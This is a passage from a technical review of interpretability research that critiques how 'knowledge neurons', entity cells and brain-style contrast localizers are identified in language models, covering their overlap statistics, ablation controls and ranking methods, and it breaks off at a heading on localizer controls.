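
The baseline also shows a limit of paraphrase filtering. Even after the filter, two facts with different relations shared nearly two of their four neurons. The filter keeps neurons that are active on almost everything, like neuron C in the earlier example.

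### What the overlap figures can and cannot rule out

By the 2×2 logic described earlier, the search needed to filter neurons using a second fact in the same template, such as the capital of France, but it did not. The overlap figures are a partial, later check, and they rule out some explanations better than others.

Facts with different relations share only 0.09 neurons on average, which is good evidence that attribution doesn't select neurons that matter for every fact. But such facts usually also differ in subject, wording and answer, so neurons tied to any of these would produce a low overlap too. Facts with the same relation share 1.23 neurons on average, about 30% of a fact's neurons, and these shared neurons can't be specific to one fact.

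The remaining 70% may not be specific either. Imagine a relation with 100 facts and ten possible answers, each correct for ten facts. Every fact has one neuron tied to the relation and three tied to its answer word. Two facts chosen at random have the same answer with probability 9/99, or about 0.09, so the average number of neurons they have in common is

$$1 + 3 \times \tfrac{9}{99} \approx 1.27$$

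This is close to the published 1.23, although no neuron in the example is specific to a single fact. Measuring the overlap between pairs of facts with the same relation and answer would also be useful. If the birthplace facts for two people born in Shanghai share most of their neurons, those neurons are probably tied to "Shanghai".

The suppression result can't show that these neurons are specific to one fact, because the search selected them for their effect on the correct answer. The much smaller effect in the baseline shows that attribution finds influential neurons. To show that they are also specific, the researchers would have to suppress the neurons for Ireland's capital and measure the effect on the answer "Paris" in a prompt about France.

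Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on web text. For each fact, they collected up to ten texts that contained both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, and −0.018 on random texts. This extends the result beyond the original templates, but the comparison has a confound. The hidden word in the control texts about the subject was a random one, so a neuron that responds whenever a city name belongs in the blank would show the same difference.

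Some of their examples are more informative because the subject and answer stay the same. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence that described Dublin as Ireland's most iconic destination. These neurons evidently respond to more than the two names. They could still be neurons for the relation "capital of". A matching sentence about Paris and France would test this.

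Before editing facts, Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that appeared for fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. Editing these neurons made the new answer the model's top prediction in a modest 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. The study's statistics on overlap and suppression don't use this stricter selection.

In another experiment, the researchers instead erased the outputs of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across all facts with one relation. Erasing the neurons for place of birth raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) by 106.6% on facts with that relation and by 1.1% on facts with other relations. The search for neurons tied to single facts had therefore also found neurons that matter to a whole relation.

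### The same search finds neurons for grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues applied the search to sentences in which BERT has to choose between determiners such as "that" and "those". They took 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun from BLiMP and put each into 1,000 sentence frames. The search identified one neuron in the second-to-last layer for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that" (an appendix table gives 88% and 81%). It identified another neuron, one layer below, for 100% of the combinations with "these" or "those". It identified neither neuron for determiners of the opposite grammatical number.

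This search has a better contrast than the search for facts. "This" and "that" are both singular but are different words, so a neuron found for both is unlikely to be tied to one answer word. If the neuron isn't also found for "these" and "those", that shows it doesn't respond to determiners in general. The separation was not perfect, because one neuron in the last layer passed for at least 90% of the combinations with "this" and "that" but also for 3% of the combinations with "these", where its effect was strong. The researchers excluded it.

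Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural modifiers tested, including "several" and "two", which were not used in the search. It also raised the probability of most singular modifiers. Suppressing the singular neuron had a roughly opposite but weaker effect. Yet BERT usually still chose the correct form. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the most affected set of sentences, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets.

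Niu and colleagues argue that the neurons have a concentrated influence but don't determine the model's final output. They cite similarly weak results for facts. In earlier tests, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. An answer can also remain the model's most probable one after its probability falls by 29%.

They also found that suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "scattered". English allows "scattered" before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but people use it more often with plurals. They conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and does not encode a grammatical rule. But even if the neuron did represent that the noun is plural, a good model should assign "scattered" a lower probability without that information. A better test would be whether suppression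 also lowers its probability before a singular noun such as "rioting". If it does, the neuron probably responds to more than grammatical number.

### Does a shared method imply a shared mechanism?

Niu and colleagues suggest from these results that BERT may handle grammar and facts with the same mechanism. Both searches found neurons mainly in the top layers. The share of prompts in which a neuron had to appear was also similar, at 62% to 78% for determiners and 52% to 96% for facts. The similarity of attribution score patterns across prompts, where 1 means identical, was 0.55 to 0.67 for the determiner sets and 0.21 to 0.87 for the factual relations.

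Much of this similarity could come from the search method. It adjusts its threshold until an average of two to five neurons remain, so it returns a small group for almost any task. It also measures neurons at the blank, where the layers closest to the output have the most direct effect on the predicted word. Two unrelated mechanisms could therefore produce similar statistics.

To test for a shared mechanism, a researcher could suppress the plural neuron while BERT predicts factual answers, and suppress fact neurons while it predicts determiners. If each suppression affected only its own task, the mechanisms would be at least partly separate, even if the neurons were in the same layer. Similar layers and thresholds can't replace this test. They do suggest that finding a few influential neurons in the top layers is not evidence that a model stores knowledge there, because the same search also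 finds such neurons for "these" and "those".

Niu and colleagues then repeated causal tracing on grammar with GPT-2 XL. For facts, Meng and colleagues had found an early peak in the MLPs and a later one in attention. This separation did not appear for determiners. For subject-verb agreement, the MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, later than attention, which peaked around layer 25. The average over factual prompts did show the original separation, along with a weaker late effect in the MLPs. Niu and colleagues emphasize that many individual facts don't fit the original pattern, but their averages differ between grammar and facts, which counts against a single mechanism.

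One test of how far a ROME edit extends used grammar. ROME, which edits a model by changing one MLP, changed the verb the model writes after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had linked "The authors" to "is" without changing how the model treats plural subjects in general.

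For facts, they introduced two criteria. The synonym criterion requires an edit to carry over to other expressions with the same meaning. After an edit made the model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They tested this more systematically with 568 edits to people's fields of work. If an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should assign "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" as his occupation. The symmetry criterion requires the edit to work in reverse. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

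In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, 96% to 100% of the edits worked on the original prompt, but scores for synonyms and symmetry were much lower. The synonym failures are more serious because they suggest that the edit is tied to particular words. Symmetry is a less convincing test of location because Meng and colleagues had already found that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately. Also, making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't imply that it is no longer the capital of Italy.

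### The same neurons for many facts

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, looked for knowledge neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small. For each of 20 factual prompts, he listed the 20 neurons with the highest attribution. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the lists, even though the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". A neuron that stored a single fact would not appear on so many lists.

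Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh explains that these neurons push the model toward common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. He describes them as routing information that attention has already supplied. Copying the 20 activations between five pairs of prompts about capitals didn't transfer any answers, but five pairs is too few to show much.

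This was not a full replication, because Balogh ranks neurons on individual prompts and doesn't mention the paraphrase filter. But the filter would probably have kept the eight recurring neurons, since neurons that rank highly for almost every fact should also rank highly for paraphrases of a single fact.

The rise in probability is harder to reconcile with the original formula. If removing a neuron makes the answer more likely, $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$ is negative, and the 20% threshold would exclude that neuron. Balogh may have ranked scores by absolute value, or neurons that help separately may hurt in combination, but he doesn't specify which. The recurrence of the neurons is therefore stronger evidence than the 8-point rise is that the search can select something other than facts.

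The recurrence also seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.09 that Dai and colleagues reported across relations, but the two studies used different methods and models. Balogh took 20 neurons from a single layer and used only 20 prompts, while Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons per fact from all 12 layers and covered 27,738 facts. GPT-2 predicts the next word, and "the" is often a plausible continuation of an unfinished sentence. BERT fills a blank using the text on both sides, which may make such words less likely. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Running the full search on GPT-2 and reporting the overlap within and across relations would show how much of the conflict comes from the model.

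Four of Balogh's eight neurons also appear in the lists of grammar neurons that Niu and colleagues published for GPT-2, assuming that both studies number the neurons in the same way. Niu and colleagues list numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer among the neurons for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and number 2173 among those for singular verbs. A researcher with only one set of prompts could have described the same neuron as storing a fact, a pronoun's gender or a verb's number.

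### Neurons that change with the wording

Later studies make narrower claims about what these neurons respond to. The table compares the prompts and controls in each search.

| Study | Kept the same across prompts | Varied across prompts | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | The fact | Wording | Neurons chosen by activation |
| Chen and colleagues | The fact | Wording | Neurons from other wordings and random neurons |
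| Liu and colleagues | The relation | Subject and answer | Other relations and random neurons |
| *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* | The subject | The attribute in the prompt | General prompts and neurons for other subjects |

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that paraphrases of a fact share the same neurons. They searched for these neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 27,610 facts from ParaRel. The wordings "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to similar neurons for the fact that Suleiman I was a Shah, but to different neurons for the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor.

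They measured this with a consistency score:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the consistent facts in Llama 3 averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. These percentages depend on the cutoff, and each additional wording can lower a score by adding neurons to the denominator, but low scores were common under every method.

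The original search could easily obscure this inconsistency because, when too few neurons passed, Dai and colleagues lowered the share of prompts in which a neuron had to appear. An average of four neurons per fact therefore doesn't mean the same four appear in most wordings.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the differences matter by erasing the neurons found for one wording and testing whether the erasure carried over to other wordings of the same fact. In Llama 3 8B, the carry-over score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons from all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but increased the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 105%. Favouring neurons with high and stable scores across wordings gave a carry-over score of 0.30 and increased perplexity by only 9%.

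Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They add that attention helps select the neurons for each query. When they weakened the strongest attention connections for a query, the neurons found for that query became much less active, while random neurons and neurons found for other wordings changed little.

The neurons may change because the model retrieves one fact through different neurons depending on the question, or because the search finds neurons that respond to the question's template. The study's controls can't distinguish between these explanations, because random neurons would have little effect in either case. The study also needed to test other people with the same wording. If the neurons found for "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of" also appear when other politicians are named in that sentence,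 they probably respond to the template, but if they appear only for Ahlhaus, the case that recall depends on the question is much stronger.

### Neurons for relations and entities

Liu and colleagues' search for relation neurons in Llama 2, described earlier, shows how widely a relation's influence can spread. For each relation, they selected 3,000 of the about 836,000 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. Setting 3,000 random neurons to zero hardly changed the model's accuracy, so the losses from zeroing the selected neurons were not just due to the number removed. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, whereas the attribution search had mainly found neurons near BERT's output.

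Many of these neurons seem to work only in combination. When Liu and colleagues increased the number they suppressed from 1,000 to 3,000, the model failed on 103 additional test prompts across the 12 relations. Suppressing only the extra 2,000 neurons made it fail on 25 of those prompts. The number of neurons they had to suppress to lower accuracy also varied by relation. For the constellation a star belongs to, suppressing 50 neurons reduced accuracy from 80% to 50%, while for people's occupations the model kept about 20% accuracy even after they suppressed 50,000.

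Different relations also shared neurons. The groups for a person's father and mother had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, partly because the two datasets contain many of the same people. Suppressing the father neurons also lowered accuracy on questions about mothers. In other cases, suppressing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another.

A small group of high-scoring fact neurons may therefore be only part of a much larger set. Some neurons in the group may also be involved in the whole relation, not just the one fact. A researcher who tested only paraphrases of one fact would miss both problems.

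*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* searches for neurons tied to a subject, which Yona and colleagues call entity cells. Their prompts have the form "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", with the attribute taken from a list of 100. They record each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and express it as $z$, the number of standard deviations from its average on 399 general prompts. They then rank neurons by

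$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with a mean of 6 scores 36 if its standard deviation is 1, but only 12 if its standard deviation is 3. The highest-ranked neuron therefore responds strongly and consistently to the name, whatever the attribute. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons for 200 entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by multiplying the neurons' activations by negative numbers. Multiplying the Obama neuron by −3 reduced a normalized measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed this type of test. Measuring recall about a different subject is a good control. But a negative multiplier reverses a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, which could damage recall even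 if the model doesn't need the neuron. Setting the activation to zero would be a better test of whether the model needs it.

They also tested whether one neuron is enough to recover facts about an entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average activation for all entities, and then activated the neuron for the missing person or place. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with the average alone. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which makes 63.3% somewhat optimistic but can't easily explain such a large gap.

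The Obama neuron also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name, and one neuron ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts. This is good evidence that these neurons don't respond to only one exact spelling. The evidence is less clear for the full list of neurons. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Since Yona and colleagues measure activation at the last token of the name, these neurons may respond to "Madrid" and "Troy" as words. But Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons despite ending in the same word. Testing a set of name pairs like these would show how often the neuron responds to the entity and how often to the word.

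The results also depend on the model. After further training to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. In other model families, only 33 to 40 neurons passed the suppression test. Activating these neurons restored knowledge for 23 of 37 entities in OLMo-7B, but only 5 of 40 in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. There is therefore strong evidence of entity cells for many well-known names in one model, but weak evidence that they explain how models recall facts in general. Even an entity cell that passes these tests isn't tied to a single fact, because the search selects neurons that stay active when the attribute changes.

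### A selection rule with both controls

A search for single-fact neurons needs to look for neurons that behave consistently across paraphrases of a fact and differently for other facts stated in the same wording. For the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. **Prepare the wordings.** Write at least ten paraphrases that the model completes correctly, and reserve some of them for the final test.
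2. **Prepare three groups of controls.** In each wording, use other landmarks outside Rome, other landmarks in Rome, and the Colosseum with other relations. Keep the groups separate. Otherwise, if few landmarks are in Rome, a neuron for "Rome" could pass by being inactive for nearly all the controls.
3. **Score the neurons with logits.** For each prompt, measure how much the difference between the logits of "Rome" and a competing city changes when the neuron is set to its average activation. For questions about other relations, also measure the effect on the correct answer to that question.
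4. **Apply both filters.** Keep a neuron if it passes a fixed threshold in at least 70% of the Colosseum wordings and on no more than 10% of the prompts in each control group.
5. **Estimate the number of false positives.** Build imaginary facts by combining prompts about different landmarks, run the same search on each, and count how many neurons pass.
6. **Test the surviving neurons on the reserved wordings.** Suppress them and compare the effect on the Colosseum with the effect on the controls.

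The 70% figure is Dai and colleagues' starting threshold, and the 10% figure comes from their editing filter. Both are reasonable defaults, but the researcher should set them before looking at the results.

Logits matter in the third step because probabilities can make a neuron for an answer look like a neuron for a fact. Suppose a neuron always adds 2 to the logit of "Rome". If "Rome" would otherwise have a probability of 0.50 after the Colosseum prompt, the neuron raises it to 0.88. After the Louvre prompt, it might raise the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0007. A score based on probability would make the neuron appear to matter only for the Colosseum, although it has the same effect on the logit in both prompts.

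The researcher should count large effects in either direction on the control prompts. A neuron that strengthens whichever city is correct will favour "Rome" for the Colosseum and "Paris" for the Louvre. If the researcher counted only effects that favour "Rome", this neuron would wrongly appear specific to the Colosseum.

The false-positive check is essential because the search covers so many neurons. In BERT, if only one neuron in 10,000 passed by chance, the search would still return about four per fact, close to the published average of 4.13. For the same reason, the researcher shouldn't relax the thresholds until a chosen number of neurons remains. If no neuron passes, the result is that the search found no single neuron specific to the fact. This may happen often, because Chughtai and colleagues found that correct answers often come from several components whose contributions add up.

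## Comparing average activations between two sets of prompts

Knowledge neurons are searched for one fact at a time. To locate a whole ability, such as understanding sentences or working out what someone else believes, researchers have borrowed the functional localizer from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by scanning their brain as they read sentences and then strings of made-up words, and selecting the areas that respond more to the sentences. The same comparison is easy to run on a model because it needs no gradients or patching. But like any difference in averages, it also picks up differences that the researcher didn't intend.

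### How a localizer selects units

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on target prompts, which call for the ability, and control prompts, which don't.
2. Record the activation of every unit on each prompt, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Calculate a t-statistic for each unit, which measures how reliably its activation differs between the two sets.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest values.
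5. Set those units to zero and test the model on separate tasks that need the ability.

In most of these studies, a unit is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, not an MLP neuron. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. Setting an entry to zero removes what all the earlier layers have added to it.

The t-statistic is usually Welch's version, which allows the two sets to vary by different amounts:

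$$t = \frac{\bar a_T - \bar a_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the unit's mean activation on the target ($T$) or control ($C$) prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of prompts. The table shows three invented units.

| Unit | Target mean | Control mean | Standard deviation in each set | $t$ with 10 prompts per set | $t$ with 240 prompts per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
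| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 21.9 |
| B | 30 | 26 | 10 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −4.5 | −21.9 |

For unit A with 10 prompts per set, the calculation is $0.4 / \sqrt{0.04/10 + 0.04/10} \approx 4.5$. Unit B has a difference ten times as large but ranks lower because its activation varies so much from prompt to prompt. Unit C's activation differs between the two sets as reliably as A's, but in the opposite direction. None of these values measures how much the model's output depends on the unit, so the procedure ends with an ablation.

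The fourth step returns 1,310 units for any two sets of prompts. With ten prompts per set, the top 1% would have t-values above about 2.55 even if the activations were pure noise, and a t-value that high would look significant in a single test.

### Sentences against strings of nonwords

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their prompts from brain research: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". They then ablated the top units in 10 models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested the models on two grammar benchmarks and one of broader language understanding. Averaging their published scores over the 10 models gives 73.3% for the intact models, 44.8% without the top 1% of language units, and 70.9% without a random 1%. On BLiMP, one of the grammar benchmarks, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 58.7%, where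 guessing scores 50%. In Gemma-2B, removing 46 units lowered the average score from 69.7% to 45.4%.

These units clearly matter, but the ablation doesn't show that they are specific to language. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in that state could not perform any verbal task, which includes arithmetic posed in words. The ablation therefore can't show whether the model's other abilities would survive the loss of language, as some stroke patients' abilities do.

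Hanna and colleagues object that the damage could come from outlier units, whose activations can be 20 times as large as others in the same layer. They argue that comparing activations tends to select such units, and that setting them to zero can ruin a model whatever they represent. The first point applies less to a t-statistic than to a raw difference, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged. The second is harder to dismiss. Ablating a random 1% of units in Gemma-2B lowered its average score by more than 9 points, while ablating a random 0.5% lowered it by less than one point. This may be because some of the larger sets included a few units that the model needs for nearly everything it does.

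The contrast itself also mixes several properties. Sentences differ from nonword strings in grammar, in meaning and in the familiarity of their words. They may differ in length too. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to at most 12 tokens, and because tokenizers usually split a nonword into several pieces, many nonword strings probably ended after a few items. Two further conditions help separate words from grammar:

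| | Real words | Nonwords |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical order | "The speech that the politician prepared was too long" | "After the bonter melivered the perlen" |
| Scrambled order | "In because new robbery soon every angry directions" | "Was during cusarist fick prell pront" |

The localizer compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. When AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units on new examples of all four conditions, the average response followed the same pattern as in the brain. It was highest for sentences, lower for scrambled words and for grammatical nonsense, and lowest for scrambled nonwords. The units also responded less to equations, computer code and random characters than to sentences, so they don't simply respond to everything except nonwords.

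An average over all the selected units still can't show whether any single unit combines words and grammar. Suppose half of the units have an activation of 4 when the words are real and 0 otherwise, and the other half have an activation of 4 when the order is grammatical and 0 otherwise. The averages for the four conditions would be 4, 2, 2 and 0, the same pattern, although no unit responds to both. Reporting the four values for each unit would show whether any unit does.

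### False beliefs and hard sums

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for theory of mind and the multiple demand network. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. The multiple demand network is a set of brain areas that become more active as a task gets harder, and arithmetic is one way to engage it. There was evidence of specialized units for theory of mind in four of the 10 models and for arithmetic in three.

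Their scores for individual models suggest one reason, which is that some of the models may lack the ability the researchers were trying to locate. On questions about characters with false beliefs, each with two possible answers, four of the 10 models scored about 50% or lower before any ablation, and one scored 10%. Averaged over all 10 models, accuracy was 61.7% before ablation, 50.9% without the theory-of-mind units and 53.8% without random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units lowered accuracy far more, from 81.8% to 46.9%, while ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered it to 77.1%.

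*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two localizers much more thoroughly, using 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models ranged from 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 stories about a person's false belief with 10 about an outdated photograph, map or record. The arithmetic localizer compared 100 hard problems, which added or subtracted numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones that used numbers from 1 to 20.

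For each localizer, Jamaa and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random selections of the same size. They tested the language models on three false-belief benchmarks and a mathematics benchmark, and the vision-language models on two benchmarks that combine images with reasoning. Ablating the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating the controls on any benchmark. On the mathematics problems, ablating the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than ablating either the top or the random ones.

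They then found that ablating the top arithmetic units lowered accuracy on all three false-belief benchmarks more than ablating the top theory-of-mind units did. A researcher who had run only the arithmetic localizer and the false-belief benchmarks could have reported the arithmetic units as theory-of-mind units.

The ranking method makes the result for the bottom units less surprising. Jamaa and colleagues describe these as the units with the lowest activation for the task, but they ranked units by the signed t-value. The bottom 1% therefore contains units like C in the earlier table, which respond more to the easy sums than to the hard ones. Activations can also be negative, so a unit that moves from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones would rank near the bottom even though its response is stronger. Units that don't distinguish the two sets have t-values near zero and fall in the middle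 of the ranking. This still doesn't show that the localizer works, because the top units did no better against random ones.

### Why these localizers may have failed

Ten stories per set are very few for ranking over 100,000 units. They are enough to find the theory-of-mind areas in a human brain, but a brain scan averages over many neighbouring neurons, while each unit in a model is measured separately. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that having so few stories may explain why their theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers. But the arithmetic localizer also failed, with 100 problems per set, so a shortage of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

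The contrasts are poorly suited to isolating the intended abilities. In one of the false-belief stories, a family leaves a game early and never learns the final score. One of the control stories describes how books from the early 1900s recorded a country's economic success before a plague. The two stories differ in topic, period and whether they follow particular people, and ten stories are too few for such differences to average out. The arithmetic sets, in contrast, are too similar. Both require addition and subtraction, so the activity of a unit that performs these operations on large and small numbers alike will cancel out. The remaining differences between the sets include the size of the numbers and how many digits they have. The localizer also relies on harder problems producing more activity, as they do in the brain, but a standard transformer performs the same sequence of operations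 on each token however hard the problem is.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models have separate units for these abilities. The researchers studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs with different correct answers. In one social pair, a colleague either takes credit for someone's work or helps with a flat tire, which changes the emotion the model should predict. The researchers used a gradient method to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the change in the answer, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

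They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from the other member of the pair and tested the model on every other task.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

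Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so neurons for words about people and feelings could produce part of the social result. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but couldn't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result, though GPT-2 is much smaller, so it may also represent those meanings less precisely.

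The table makes it likely that large models have some neurons specialized for social reasoning, although this effect is the weakest of the four. It doesn't show which part of the earlier localizers was at fault, because Han and colleagues changed the prompts, scoring method, type of unit and replacement value, and used only large models.

### The same statistic with closer pairs

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompts, because it keeps the t-statistic, the 1% cutoff and the residual-stream units. The researchers compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They took the absolute value of each activation before calculating $t$, which avoids the problem with negative activations.

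Selecting units separately from two halves of the sentences gave sets that shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the contrast. Two random selections would share about 1%. Another control repeated the search using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical", and the overlap was 1.03%. If the method tended to pick outlier units or units that respond to BLiMP's sentence templates, the two sets would have shared many units in this control too.

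Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros also produced larger drops than ablating random units, which helps answer the objection to zero-ablation. But the effect ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek, where results were inconsistent. So a model does not always rely on the selected units, even when the selection is stable.

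The main finding is that different types of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "these" and a plural noun, share units. The sets of units for different types overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for grammatical contrasts that don't involve agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models.

One of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units. They interpret the overlap as evidence that the agreement units mainly track syntax, because it is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is only slightly lower, and it is well above the overlap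 with other grammatical contrasts. Some of the shared units may respond to any word that fits poorly with the rest of the sentence. They also did not test whether ablating the shared units affects agreement more than other grammar.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built much larger localizers for theory of mind, with 1,400 prompts that GPT-5 wrote from the materials of earlier brain studies. In one of the four sets, the target and control prompts tell the same story, so the people, the topic and most of the wording cancel when the activations are compared. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch shows him an offer of 1 euro and he rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he ends up with.

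Another set compares stories about false beliefs and desires with more than one kind of control, including outdated photographs and descriptions of people. This allows a stricter selection rule that scores each unit by its lowest t-value across all target-control pairs. A unit that responds to any mention of people could have a t-value of 6 against the photographs but only 0.4 against the descriptions, and would score 0.4. Tsvilodub and colleagues also kept at most 1% of units, all with statistically significant t-values, and tested each model only on datasets where it performed above chance.

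They ablated the selected units in 20 language models and, as a control, an equal number of units whose t-values were closest to zero. Ablating the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as in irony. In their statistical model, theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25. This was only 0.06 more than the drop from ablating the control units, which must therefore have been about 0.19. Statistical models of this kind normally use a log-odds scale, on which 0.06 is about 1.5 percentage points for a language model near 50% accuracy.

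It is also unclear how specific the units are. The data did not support the prediction that ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language ability. Only two of the four prompt sets produced units that clearly mattered more than the controls, and ablating the units from the set that includes Nora and Ben also harmed general language ability. In additional tests on selected models, ablation had a similar effect on entity tracking, which requires a model to remember which object is in which box. In many false-belief stories, someone moves an object, so the units may help the model track the situation rather than anyone's beliefs. The stricter selection rule did not clearly change the size of the effects.

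### When the ranking method changes the result

Even with the same two sets of prompts, the result can depend on how the researcher ranks the units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for MLP neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models from five families. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's predictions, and then set the top neurons for each language to zero.

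Removing the Chinese neurons harmed predictions of Chinese text significantly more than predictions of English text in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons harmed predictions of English text significantly more in only five. Taken alone, this suggests that most models have neurons specific to Chinese but none specific to English.

When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, English became significant in seven of the nine models they report, and Chinese dropped to seven. The languages are tied by number of models, although the paper describes the result as a reversal of the asymmetry. The two rankings select different neurons because a neuron can be very active on English text with little effect on the predictions. A localizer's t-statistic has the same limitation, since it also measures activation rather than effect.

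A combined measure gave a more stable result under the first ranking. Let $D_{zh,en}$ be the harm to English from removing the Chinese neurons, and define the other three values in the same way:

$$I = (D_{zh,zh} - D_{zh,en}) + (D_{en,en} - D_{en,zh})$$

Suppose removing the Chinese neurons raises the prediction error by 10 on Chinese and 1 on English, while removing the English neurons raises it by 4 on Chinese and 3 on English. The first bracket is 10 − 1 = 9 and the second is 3 − 4 = −1, so $I$ is 8. Removing either set disrupts Chinese more than English, and adding the brackets cancels this general difference between the languages. In the actual results, $I$ was significantly positive in all 17 models. This supports the claim that some neurons matter more for one language than the other, but not the claim that only Chinese has such neurons.

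### Controls for a localizer

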